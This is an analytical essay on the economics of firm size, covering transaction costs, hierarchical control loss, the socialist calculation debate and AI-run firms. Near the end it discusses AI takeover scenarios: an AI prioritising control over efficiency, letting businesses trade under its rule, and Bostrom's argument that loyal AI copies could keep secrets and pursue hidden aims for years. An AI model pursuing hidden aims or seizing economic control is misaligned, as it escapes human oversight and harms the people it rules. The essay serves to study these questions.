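- If the publisher owns the press, the printer earns nothing extra unless they reach a deal. He gets half of the $50,000, which is $25,000, and would lose $5,000 by making the effort. He doesn't make it, and together they miss a net gain of $20,000.

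The publisher has the same problem if the printer owns the press. She will spend less on promoting an author because the printer can demand half the profit from every reprint. Whoever owns the press, the other party has less incentive to invest, so ownership should go to the party whose investment matters more. A merger makes sense if gaining control improves the buyer's performance by more than losing control harms the seller's. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 to cover more people and more assets.

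This explains why step 2 of Williamson's thought experiment fails. The new owner would have to promise in advance how he will use his residual control, but residual control covers exactly the decisions that nobody could specify in advance.

The two theories disagree about whether buying a supplier lets a company learn more about it. Grossman and Hart assume it doesn't, because the company could have sent the same auditors in while the supplier was independent. Williamson thinks auditors learn more inside a firm, since an independent supplier's staff will cover up costs to protect their employer's profits. On his view, mergers have an advantage that Grossman and Hart's property rights theory leaves out.

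### Influence costs

Employees can also waste resources trying to sway their bosses. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, call the resulting losses influence costs. These losses include the time and ingenuity that staff spend on lobbying, and the bad decisions that result from lobbying or from attempts to prevent it. If a head office has to decide which of ten divisions will get a new factory, all ten managers have a reason to spend weeks on presentations and flattering forecasts. Ten independent companies would have no common boss to lobby, although each might still have to persuade a bank.

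Head office can't prevent this effort by announcing that it will ignore all lobbying. Staff who lobby often know something useful, and once they have said it, head office does better by acting on it. Staff can predict this, so they lobby anyway.

In his survey of these theories, Crémer finds that they all rely on the owner being able to act after making a promise, which means the promise isn't credible. This problem can arise even if the owner is competent and not greedy. In Crémer's 1995 model, a manager works hard partly because good results are the only way to prove her ability. If a merger lets the owner observe her ability directly, the owner will forgive a bad year, so the manager has less reason to work hard. Most of these costs arise because people have separate interests, which copies of one AI system might not have.

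### Growth beyond the efficient size

All these theories are about the efficient size of a firm, given the technology and laws of the time. They don't imply that a firm must stop growing at that size. If the bicycle company insisted on making all twelve parts, its management costs would be $780,000, which is $280,000 more than the cheapest arrangement. In a competitive market, the extra cost might ruin the company. But a company with large profits from another business, or a government with the power to tax, could pay the difference for years.

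A firm might profit from expanding even if it becomes less efficient. Coase quotes the economist Frank Knight, who observed that the prospect of monopoly gives firms a powerful reason to keep expanding. A company that bought all its competitors could raise its prices, and its owners would gain if this brought in more than the extra cost of management. In many countries competition law restricts such mergers, but that is a legal limit, separate from inefficiency.

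Some people might also want control for its own sake. Coase considered whether employers might pay workers more than the market wage just to direct them. He thought this couldn't explain most firms, because people who direct others are usually paid for it. But he mentioned small shopkeepers who were said to earn less than their own assistants. An agent with a strong enough desire for power could accept the same kind of loss on a much larger scale.

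These theories also assume that people trade voluntarily and that courts protect property. Coase contrasts firms, which arise by agreement, with economic planning, which a state imposes on an industry. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership makes an exception for anything that a government or someone else has taken by force. In their example, the printer can hold out for a better price only because the publisher can't take the press by force.

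A conqueror can profit from a territory without managing it efficiently, as long as he takes more from it than he spends on seizing and holding it. He may not need to manage it much. Hanson notes that ancient empires sometimes covered wide areas but took little part in most activities there, as long as they received tribute. Rome could take Egypt's grain without running the farms better than the Egyptians did.

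## How control is lost as a hierarchy grows

A conqueror who only wants tribute can leave people to run their own farms, but anyone who wants a large organisation to carry out a plan has to tell its members what to do and find out what they have done. In 1934 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and E. A. G. Robinson argued that the difficulty of doing this is what stops firms from growing.

If a firm doubles its workers, machines and land, it ought to double its output at the same cost per unit, so no size would be better than any other. A firm can have a best size only if it can't double something it needs, which Kaldor, in *The Equilibrium of the Firm*, took to be the ability to coordinate. He separated coordination from supervision. Supervision means checking that people do what they agreed to do, and a firm can get more of it by hiring more foremen. Coordination means deciding what the firm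 should do, and each decision has to fit with all the others. Kaldor concluded that a single mind must consider them all. A second managing director wouldn't double the firm's capacity to coordinate, because each director would have to think about everything the other decided.

Kaldor added that a firm needs coordination mainly when conditions change. In a perfectly stable economy, it could repeat last year's decisions, and nothing would limit its size. Robinson thought coordination would limit the size of firms even in settled conditions. Their argument gave no way to calculate the size at which a firm should stop growing.

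### Williamson's model

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, began his explanation of how control is lost with experiments in which Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. After eighteen people had each copied the previous person's drawing, an owl had become a recognisable cat. Names and numbers in the stories rarely survived more than a few retellings, and people who had changed a story often believed that they had kept everything important. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reports that almost all later experiments of this kind have found the same thing.

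When a company adds a layer of managers, orders and reports are retold one more time. The chief executive also has more to know about, and if her time was already full, she has to give up some detail about the old parts to learn about the new ones. Kenneth Boulding remarked that the heads of large, authoritarian organisations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

Williamson called the combined effect control loss. Conflicting aims make it worse, but it would occur even if all subordinates wanted exactly what their superiors wanted. Loyalty alone therefore wouldn't remove it, whether the subordinates were people or AI copies.

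His firm is a pyramid with n layers. One person sits at the top, every manager supervises s people (the span of control), and the bottom layer has sⁿ⁻¹ production workers. The model also needs:

- a, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out, between 0 and 1
- β, the ratio of pay at one rank to pay at the rank below
- w₀, the pay of a production worker
- P, the price of a unit of output, and r, the cost of materials and other non-wage inputs for that unit

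An order from the top goes through n − 1 transmissions before it reaches the workers, so only aⁿ⁻¹ of the original intention survives. If a worker under perfect control would make one unit, the firm makes (as)ⁿ⁻¹ units. Its profit is approximately

(P − r)(as)ⁿ⁻¹ − w₀sⁿ/(s − β)

where the second term is the pay of the whole staff.

Suppose that every manager supervises ten people and that each rank earns 1.5 times as much as the one below. Each year, a production worker earns $50,000 and, under perfect control, would produce goods worth $100,000 after the cost of materials. If a is 0.9, the results for three to seven layers are as follows.

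| Layers | Production workers | Fraction surviving | Revenue per worker | Staff pay per worker | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.81 | $81,000 | $58,625 | $2.2 million |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.73 | $72,900 | $58,794 | $14.1 million |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.66 | $65,610 | $58,819 | $67.9 million |
| 6 | 100,000 | 0.59 | $59,049 | $58,823 | $22.6 million |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 0.53 | $53,144 | $58,823 | −$5.7 billion |

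The fifth layer is worth adding because it gives the firm ten times as many workers, and each still brings in about half as much profit as before. A sixth layer would cut total profit by two-thirds, because revenue per worker would barely cover pay. The firm should therefore stop at five layers, with 10,000 workers and 1,111 managers.

In Williamson's model, a firm's size is limited because the fraction of work that serves the firm's purpose falls as the hierarchy grows. Managers' pay doesn't set the limit. Staff pay per worker, including managers' pay, hardly changes after the fourth layer. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, credit Beckmann with proving in 1960 that managers' pay rises roughly in proportion to a firm's size and so can't limit it.

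If n can take any value, the most profitable number of layers is

n* = 1 + ln[ (w₀/(P − r)) × (s/(s − β)) × (ln s/ln(as)) ] / ln a

In the example, n* is about 5.6, or about 39,000 workers. As a approaches 1, ln a approaches zero and n* grows without bound. If a were exactly 1, the firm would make a profit of about $41,000 per worker at any size, and each new layer would multiply its total profit by about ten.

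The best size is extremely sensitive to a. With the other figures unchanged, it would be about 80 workers if a were 0.8, and about 8 billion, roughly the population of the world, if a were 0.95. Rising wages and flooded markets would stop any firm before it grew that large, but a modest improvement in communication could effectively remove loss of control as a limit on its size.

Managers who supervise fewer people can explain orders more carefully, but the firm then needs more layers. Suppose that cutting the span from ten to five raised a from 0.9 to 0.95. A seven-layer firm would then have 15,625 workers, and 0.74 of the original intention would reach them, compared with 0.66 in the five-layer firm. Profit would still be only about $33 million, because the firm would have to pay 3,906 managers.

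The sixth and seventh layers reduce profit, but the seven-layer firm produces 81 times as much as the five-layer one. Output rises with every layer as long as a × s is greater than 1, so anyone willing to bear the loss could keep growing. If a ruler could conscript people for a tenth of what their service was worth to him, the formula would give about 21 layers, which would require more people than have ever lived. Williamson's model is therefore a much better explanation of why firms might stop growing than of why no army has conquered the world. Outright refusal to obey, by soldiers or officials, is a separate problem.

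### Whether the losses have to accumulate

Williamson assumed a value for *a* and didn't derive it from people's behaviour. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) reviews later attempts to derive it, and reports that Williamson's intuition has been surprisingly hard to turn into a model.

*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) treats managers as people who check whether others are working. Employees in the model get full pay unless a supervisor catches them slacking. The more people an owner watches, the less likely she is to catch any one of them, which limits how many workers she can profitably watch herself. But she can hire supervisors and watch the supervisors instead.

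Suppose the owner can watch ten workers, who each cost $60,000, work 80 per cent of the time and produce $80,000 worth of goods. She makes $200,000 a year. If she instead hires ten supervisors who also cost $60,000 and work 80 per cent of the time, each can watch eight workers as closely as she would. The 80 workers produce $6.4 million worth of goods, the 90 employees cost $5.4 million, and she makes $1 million. Another layer would give her 640 workers and a profit of $7.4 million, and she could go on adding layers forever. Control doesn't weaken at the lower levels, because somebody watches each employee just as closely at every level. This works as long as the owner earns more by supervising than she could by doing a worker's job full-time, which would bring in $100,000 here.

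Occasional supervision works only if employees can't predict when it will happen. If they can, they will work only while they are watched, and every hour of work will need an hour of supervision. Their supervisors will need just as much watching, and so on up to the owner, whose limited time will again limit the size of the firm.

Economists disagree about whether the result is sound. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. Mookherjee accepts it and describes more realistic versions in which it still holds, including one by Tsumagari where supervisors with overlapping responsibilities check each other's reports. Even if the result is right, it deals only with laziness. It doesn't cover orders that are misunderstood on their way down the hierarchy, which a closely supervised worker may still work hard to carry out.

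Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined the two approaches. In his model, a manager who slacks off supervises everyone below him less well and also directly reduces their output. Mookherjee reads the model as implying that a firm has a maximum size if nobody can work at full effort, because the shortfalls multiply from layer to layer, but not if people can only work fully or not at all. He objects that Qian doesn't explain why a manager's slackness should directly reduce output, so the limit again follows from an assumption. Goubko and Mishin instead read the paper as showing that profit keeps rising with size, though more and more slowly.

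In Goubko and Mishin's model, a firm may be able to grow forever if doubling the number of people under a manager less than doubles the cost of employing him, but it has a limit if the cost more than doubles. They cite studies which imply that doubling the size of a unit raises its manager's pay by only 15 to 32 per cent. That would suggest no limit, but they say that both cases are possible and that the question needs better measurement.

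Supervisors may also side with the people they supervise. In a 1986 model by Tirole, a worker can bribe a supervisor to hide evidence that the job was easy. The owner can prevent this by rewarding supervisors who report such evidence, but the rewards cost money. Mookherjee thinks collusion probably helps explain why larger organisations tend to be less productive, but says economists still have no workable model that derives a firm's size from it.

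A hierarchy can become more efficient at processing some kinds of information as it grows. Roy Radner showed in 1993 that a firm that organises its information processing efficiently can have increasing returns to scale, as Imas, Koh and Legg point out in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). For example, one clerk would need about 1,000 steps to add the sales figures from 1,000 branches. If each clerk adds ten figures and passes the total up, three levels of clerks can finish in about 30 steps. A million branches would need six levels and about 60 steps, so the firm could become a thousand times larger and wait only twice as long for its total. This works because a total leaves out nothing that matters to the next clerk, but an explanation of why customers in one town are leaving is much harder to compress.

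Firms can also correct errors. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that firms with effective monitoring could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. But a manager who receives the same report through two separate channels can compare the two versions and recover information that one channel lost, so this objection isn't decisive.

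Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. A badly informed boss asks the wrong questions, gets less useful answers, and knows even less the next time. But in their first simulations, control varied without collapsing. It collapsed only after they assumed that a drop in the quality of questions causes a more than proportional drop in the quality of answers. They based this assumption on memory experiments, not data from firms, and they say the model doesn't prove anything.

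### Evidence from real organisations

*Transmission control through organizational hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments using 2,363 questionnaires, suggests that a single value of *a* is misleading. It compares two ways of controlling staff. Control by results, such as sales targets, passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Control of how people do their work showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depends on local conditions. A head office may therefore be able to run a huge organisation if it needs only measurable results, but lose control of a much smaller one if it cares how the work is done.

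Employees also distort information on purpose. Hanson's *Firm Inefficiency* lists habits that seem to waste money, several of which keep leaders from learning the truth. Many firms punish people who bring bad news, a practice that a safety problem exposed at General Motors. Bosses announce their opinions before asking for advice, then penalise anyone who disagrees. Divisions keep secrets from each other, and hardly any firm records whose predictions came true. Hanson's working hypothesis is that these habits benefit the people closest to them, and that coalitions within a firm often face stronger pressure to survive than the firm does.

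He admits that each example might have a better explanation. He also doesn't compare large firms with small ones, so his list can't show that waste grows with size. Todd Zenger compared them in *Explaining Organizational Diseconomies of Scale in R&D* (1994) by surveying about 900 current and former engineers of two large technology companies. He found that smaller firms tied pay more closely to performance and attracted more talented and harder-working engineers. This finding concerns incentives, not garbled orders, so it fits Williamson's later argument about weak rewards inside large firms better than his 1967 model. The engineers chose where to work, so the survey doesn't show that the same person would work less hard in a larger firm.

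Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, tested a wider set of Williamson's ideas on 784 large American manufacturers. He looked for four problems: poor morale caused by specialisation, managers insulated from the outside world, weak rewards, and distorted communication. His statistical models indicated that these problems increase with size and reduce growth and profit. But larger firms also gain from economies of scale, and they can reduce the damage by organising into divisions. These effects largely cancel out, which would explain why large firms aren't obviously more or less profitable than smaller ones. Canbäck compared different firms at one time, so he couldn't observe whether the same firm became more bureaucratic as it grew.

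Long-run data can test whether firm size has a fixed limit. *Diseconomies of Scale*, a 2006 article by Canbäck and colleagues, points out that if each industry had one best firm size, its largest firms would lose market share as the economy grew, because there would be room for more firms of that size.

Using a century of data on the sizes of American businesses, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) found in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* that the largest 1 per cent of corporations held about 70 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 per cent by the 2010s. The share held by the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. The top firms' shares of sales and profits also rose.

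These figures are strong evidence against a fixed limit. In an earlier working paper, Canbäck noted that no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy, and Walmart now has about two million employees. But the figures don't show that firms can grow without limit. The United States has millions of corporations, so the largest 0.1 per cent are several thousand companies, and none is close to absorbing the others.

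The limit seems to have moved with technology. Concentration rose more strongly in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. In a 2021 draft of their study, Kwon and colleagues found that the timing of the rise in each industry closely matched that industry's investment in research and information technology.

This could have happened in two ways. Computers may let a head office see what distant branches are doing, which would raise *a*. Or software and research may cost so much that only a firm with enormous sales can afford them, which would favor large firms even if orders were garbled as much as before. Kwon and colleagues think stronger economies of scale fit the long-run trends, but their data on firm sizes can't show how accurately orders are passed down. Neither change would have to be large. In the example above, raising *a* from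 0.90 to 0.92 would increase the most profitable workforce from about 39,000 to about 830,000. Raising the value of what each worker could produce from $100,000 to $115,000, without raising pay, would have the same effect.

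## Whether one planner can know enough

Even if every order reached the bottom of a hierarchy intact, the people at the top would still need to know which orders to give. The best-known argument that nobody could know enough to run a whole economy comes from a debate about socialism that began in 1920. Economists later applied the same reasoning to very large firms, and some now ask whether AI has made it obsolete.

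### Mises and the missing prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises imagined a state that owns all the land, mines, factories and machines. Its citizens could still swap consumer goods, so planners might learn that people would give five cigarettes for a cigar. Planners could also decide to produce more wine and less oil. Mises thought the real difficulty would be finding the cheapest way to produce the wine.

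One of his examples was a new railway. Suppose that planners can tunnel through a mountain or go around it, and that labour costs $20 an hour.

| Route | Labour | Steel | Cost with steel at $800 a tonne | Cost with steel at $1,200 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 2 million hours | 10,000 tonnes | $48 million | $52 million |
| Around the mountain | 1 million hours | 30,000 tonnes | $44 million | $56 million |

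Planners choosing a railway route can't add hours of labour to tonnes of steel, so they need prices to compare the routes. Which route is cheaper depends on the price of steel. A high price means that other people, such as bridge builders, have valuable uses for steel, and the railway should use less of it. This price comes from many owners and users bidding against each other. If the state owns all the steel and everything made from it, there is no bidding to set a price.

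Some socialists wanted to count hours of labour instead. Mises replied that this would assign the same value to two goods that each took ten hours to make, including the work of extracting their raw materials, even if one used twice as much of a scarce material as the other. He accepted that an economy that never changed could do without economic calculation, because it could keep using the methods it had inherited.

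### Lange's trial and error

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a socialist state could find prices without private owners. Klein (1996), in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization*, describes the scheme, which other economists had helped to develop:

1. A Central Planning Board chooses a price for everything, including machines and raw materials. The first prices can be arbitrary.
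2. Managers of state firms treat these prices as given. They use the cheapest combination of inputs, and produce until making one more unit would cost as much as its price.
3. The board raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up.

If the board priced steel at $800 a tonne and factories ordered 12 million tonnes but mills made only 10 million, the board would raise the price until orders and output matched. Lange argued that ordinary markets find prices in much the same way. Klein reports that almost all economists came to accept this answer.

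Mises wrote in 1949 that Lange had explained how managers could run existing factories, but not how anyone would decide which factories and industries should exist. In a market, investors make those decisions and lose their own money if they are wrong. A state can tell its managers to act as if they were in a market, but in Mises's view it can't tell them to "play speculation and investment". Lange had a chance to test his scheme as chairman of Poland's Economic Council in the 1950s, but Klein says he never tried to put it into practice.

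### Hayek's person on the spot

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered Lange by asking where planners would get their information. Economists often assume that someone knows what everybody wants and what every factory can do. Hayek thought this assumed the problem away, because these facts exist only in pieces, often contradictory, scattered among millions of people.

Hayek accepted that a committee of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that it would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise travel half-empty. The shipper's knowledge is useful only for a short time, and a planner who waits for the annual shipping figures will miss the opportunity. Statistics also lump together things that differ in quality and location.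 A planner who reads that a region has 500 idle lorries won't learn that one of them is refrigerated and is leaving tonight for a town that needs vaccines.

Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make such decisions. But that person also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and the most famous part of the essay explains how prices convey this information. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes. The makers of the substitutes then adjust too. Hardly any of these people know why tin became more expensive, and they don't need to know in order to adjust.

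Hayek and Mises accepted that prices are an imperfect guide, but claimed that planners had nothing better. Hayek said that the adjustments prices bring about are probably never perfect, and Mises admitted that the price of a waterworks leaves out the beauty of the waterfall it spoils.

### Collecting, computing and creating knowledge

The debate involves three tasks that are difficult for planners. They have to collect knowledge from the people who have it, compute a plan from it, and create knowledge that nobody has yet. Computers affect each task differently.

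Faster computers help a planner most with calculation. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev, who is hostile to Soviet planning, writes that the Soviet government set 22 million prices. He also repeats a joke by another Soviet economist, Nikolai Fedorenko, that even computers would need 30,000 years to finish a complete plan for the following year. If finding 22 million prices meant solving 22 million linear equations, the standard method would take about 7 × 10²¹ steps. A computer that did a million steps a second would need more than 200 million years. One that did a billion billion steps a second, as the fastest supercomputers now can, would need about two hours. Real plans are harder to compute because factories can choose between many methods, but Lange had a point when he wrote in 1965 that computers had answered this part of the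 objection.

The equations are useless if the numbers in them are wrong. Sensors and sales records can capture a lot of information that used to stay in people's heads, but people can still hide what they know. A Soviet factory manager who admitted to having spare capacity could expect a higher target the next year. More computing power may help an inspector detect hidden capacity, but it doesn't give the manager a reason to report it.

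Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody tries something. Before anyone sells a new kind of phone, no record shows how many people will buy it at $900, and the customers may not know either. Hayek later described competition as a way to discover such facts, since rivals who disagree about what will sell can each test their own idea. A simulation can rule out some bad ideas without a market trial, but it relies on what people already know. More computing power therefore removes much of the second obstacle and reduces the first, but leaves most of the third in place.

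The Soviet economy fits this pattern fairly well. The economist Richard Ericson, quoted by Klein, wrote that it was particularly effective at catching up, because planners could copy a working model from abroad. They were much worse at judging whether a success had been worth the cost. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) note that the Soviet collapse discredited central planning for over a generation. But the collapse doesn't show which obstacle mattered most, since Soviet workers and managers also had little incentive to work well.

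The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and launched the first satellite in 1957. A state that can't tell whether it should make more shoes or more bicycles can still give a missile program all the resources it needs. Poor knowledge makes a planned economy wasteful, which leaves less to spend on weapons in the long run, but it limits a state's power much less than it limits how large an organization can be and still run efficiently.

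### A firm without outside prices

Large firms plan too. Their divisions trade with one another, and head office decides which to expand. Mises pointed out that a company can judge its branches separately only because markets exist for the things they use. A state-owned business can do the same as long as it operates within a market economy.

The American economist Murray Rothbard turned this into a theory of how large a firm can become. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, first published in 1962, he argued that the problem would begin before one firm owned everything. For example, if every business owned its land and could never rent it out, nobody could tell how much of a business's income came from its land. Klein applies the argument to transfer prices, the prices one division of a company charges another.

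Suppose a carmaker builds an engine for $3,000, spends another $16,500 on the rest of the car, and sells the car for $20,000. If the engine division charges the car division $2,800, it reports a loss of $200 on each engine. If it charges $3,300, it reports a profit of $300, but the company still makes $500 per car either way. If an outside supplier offers the same engine for $2,600, however, head office learns that making its own engines wastes $400 on every car.

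Rothbard thought a single outside seller would be enough to provide this check. Without one, the firm would have to make up a price, and its mistakes would grow as more markets disappeared. Klein concludes that no firm can become both the only producer and the only user of an input. Taken literally, this can't be right, since many companies make parts that nobody else makes or uses. Klein says that innovative firms are more likely to use such parts, and treats the resulting distortions as a downside of innovation. He also admits that economists have done little to test whether firms with market-based transfer prices perform better.

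Ford came unusually close to making everything it needed. In the 1920s it owned iron mines, forests and a railway, and made its own steel and glass at its River Rouge plant near Detroit. In 1928 it started a rubber plantation in Brazil, which produced very little. Rubber had a world price, so Ford could work out how much it was losing, and in 1945 it sold its Brazilian plantations for a small fraction of what it had spent. If Ford had owned every rubber plantation in the world, it could still have added up what it spent on wages and fuel, but it would have had no way to know whether somebody else could have grown the rubber for half as much.

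This suggests that losing outside prices makes a firm's mistakes harder to notice but doesn't set a definite limit on its size. The blog post *rothbard on size of firms* (2010) also separates Rothbard's point about monopoly from Coase's question about firm size. Two firms that each produced half of everything could still trade with each other and compare their costs, yet each would be far larger than any company in history.

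The limit would be strictest for a world government. *The Forgotten Contribution* (2004) quotes Rothbard as saying that a single socialist country can set roughly sensible prices by looking at the world market, but a socialist world couldn't. But anyone who took over the whole economy and abolished its markets would lose these prices only after the takeover, so the loss couldn't have prevented it.

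### AI and local knowledge

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. AI can turn local knowledge into data that a company can copy and move, and it lets a head office process far more of that data. The paper uses property rights theory, in which ownership affects how much effort people put into a business.

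One of their examples is a café chain with a head office and two local managers. Each café is worth little without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. If a manager can't pass that knowledge on, her café produces more when she owns it. She could then keep running it even if talks with head office failed, so she has more reason to learn what her customers like. Head office gains nothing from owning the ovens, because it can't use them without her. This is a formal version of Hayek's argument.

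Now suppose that software learns the customers' tastes from sales records. Head office can own both the knowledge and the ovens, and can coordinate the two cafés. In the model, central ownership is then sure to be more efficient if

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when head office directs both cafés together, and α is the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could obtain without head office. If α is 0.2, central ownership wins whenever coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It may also win below that level, depending on how much head office's own effort matters.

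The second part of the model limits how much head office can handle. If there are N similar cafés and it can process information from only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must be above 12 if the head office can process only ten cafés. If AI lets it process all 100, λ needs to be only a little above 1.2.

These results depend on the assumption that managers can make deals with head office but never with each other alone, so the model leaves out the direct trade that Hayek thought could coordinate them. It also takes the value of the cafés' output as given, whereas Mises asked how anyone would know such values without markets. The model is therefore better at explaining why a café chain might take decisions away from its managers than at showing whether one planner could run an economy.

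Retailers were using computers to centralize decisions well before current AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector, similar shares have risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

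The two retailers are good evidence that information technology can move decisions to the centre. The figures on concentration are weaker evidence, because economies of scale and mergers could have produced the same trend. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite findings that firms which invest heavily in information technology grow more in sales than in staff. They accept that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

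### Economists who disagree

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, Goldfarb objects that AI could also bring head-office knowledge to local businesses. The head office of a café chain knows a great deal about marketing and supply chains, while much of what local managers do is already written down in a manual. An independent café owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage her stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this but expect the benefits of coordination to outweigh it. Goldfarb answers that platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers many of those benefits while letting them make their own decisions.

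Much of this disagreement is about who will have access to AI. Goldfarb expects it to spread quickly, as the internet did, and sees no reason in the chapter why it wouldn't. If one company had much better AI than everyone else, his argument would be much weaker. He also doubts that the model supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism, though he leaves that question to others.

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde makes a more basic objection to planning with machine learning. He says that without markets, people have little reason to reveal what they know or to discover anything new, and that this was always a bigger problem than solving the equations. This is a strong objection to a planner who uses AI to direct people. It applies less clearly if AI systems do most of the work, since they might report their information without being paid.

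Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other cases where decisions would stay local even in an economy run by machines. Rare events leave too little data to learn from. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. They also note that machines give a planner more to predict. Each trading firm's AI would try to anticipate the others, so such an economy might be harder to plan than the one Hayek described.

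### Whether an automated firm would need competitors

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the most ambitious claims about shared knowledge. He imagines a Google whose workers and managers are all AI systems. Copies of a chief executive modelled on Sundar Pichai replace its 30,000 middle managers, and a central "mega-Sundar" absorbs whatever they learn. The copies might pass on written summaries or internal data, or engineers might change the central system's weights directly. Patel expects almost no miscommunication, but he gives only a 25 per cent chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and he does not show that knowledge can be shared without loss on this scale.

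If he is right, the firm would remove most of the first obstacle internally. A branch could send headquarters everything it had observed, including the details that a statistical report leaves out. But the firm would still know only what its own systems had observed, which wouldn't include a customer's private thoughts or a rival's unpublished research.

Low internal costs might also weaken the other obstacles. *Economic Calculation and the Organization of Markets* argues on theoretical grounds that a world without transaction costs would have no calculation problem. An AI firm might come close to this internally, but it would still face transaction costs when dealing with outsiders.

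Patel doesn't think that one giant firm would inevitably absorb the economy. He borrows an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen that a company's internal plans need an outside measure of success, which in a market is profit. Without it, a company can get better at meeting its own targets while making things that fewer people want.

A firm with no competitors could still learn from its customers, who might refuse to buy a bad product. But it couldn't tell from high profits whether it was wasting half its steel, because nobody else would be making the same product for less. It could set up ten divisions and let them compete, which would help if they tried different things. Suppose each of ten independent firms has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a valuable invention. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten overlook it is about 6 in a million. If ten divisions rely on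 the same AI model and always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

The firm could reduce this risk by training different models and giving them separate budgets, and it might run many more experiments than today's companies do. This would recreate some of the competition it had eliminated, though head office could still close a division whose results it didn't like. No one has run a large economy this way, so how well it would work is unknown.

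An AI system that prioritized control over efficiency wouldn't have to solve this problem, because it could let independent businesses trade under its rule. Steel would still have a market price, and the system could buy or tax whatever it needed.

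## Whether copies of one AI system escape the limits on firm size

Most of the costs that economists think limit the size of firms arise because people have their own interests. Managers neglect maintenance to raise this year's profit, staff lobby head office, and owners break their promises to leave a division alone. If every worker in a company were a copy of one AI system, and all the copies had the same goals, these costs might almost disappear. The company would still have to find out what its customers wanted, but it might grow far larger than any company staffed by people.

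### The argument from loyal copies

Bostrom made this argument in a passage of *Superintelligence* that a reader quotes below *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. He writes that bureaucracy and agency problems offset economies of scale in human organisations, and would presumably limit an AI project while people ran it. But the parts of an AI system need not have different preferences from the whole. He adds that loyal parts would keep secrets, since an AI system, unlike a company, would have no unhappy engineers for a rival to hire away or bribe to inform on it. It could therefore protect its lead for longer and pursue hidden aims over many years.

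In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) had already reached a similar conclusion about another technology. A whole brain emulation is a program that reproduces a person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. Its owner could cheaply fill a company with copies of one excellent worker. Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group, which he calls superorganisms. For example, an emulation that let its owner delete it whenever work ran out would be cheaper to use than one that insisted on running forever, so owners would probably make more copies of it. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general and compared these groups to social insects.

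In his 2019 post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the programmer Wei Dai applied the idea to companies. The AGI workers in his imagined company only need to obey the chief executive and don't need ambitions of their own. The company could then do without most auditing and the costly signals, such as degrees, that people use to prove their worth to employers. Suspicion that one side is hiding something would also no longer prevent good deals.

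Dai also points out that monopolies in different industries can gain by merging. Suppose that only one company makes a drug's active ingredient, at a cost of $20 a dose, and only one other company turns it into pills, at no further cost. At a price of p dollars, patients buy 100 − p doses a day. If the companies are separate, the ingredient maker earns the most by charging $60 a dose, and the pill maker then earns the most by charging $80. Together they sell 20 doses a day and earn $1,200. If they merge, the ingredient costs the combined company only $20, so its most profitable price is $60. It sells 40 doses a day and earns $1,600, so both the owners and the patients gain.

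Companies run by people can also merge for this reason, but each merger adds to their management costs. Without those costs, one merger after another could be profitable. Dai says he sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if copies share the same goals, they keep those goals when they specialise in different jobs, and differences in goals cause most of the costs of size.

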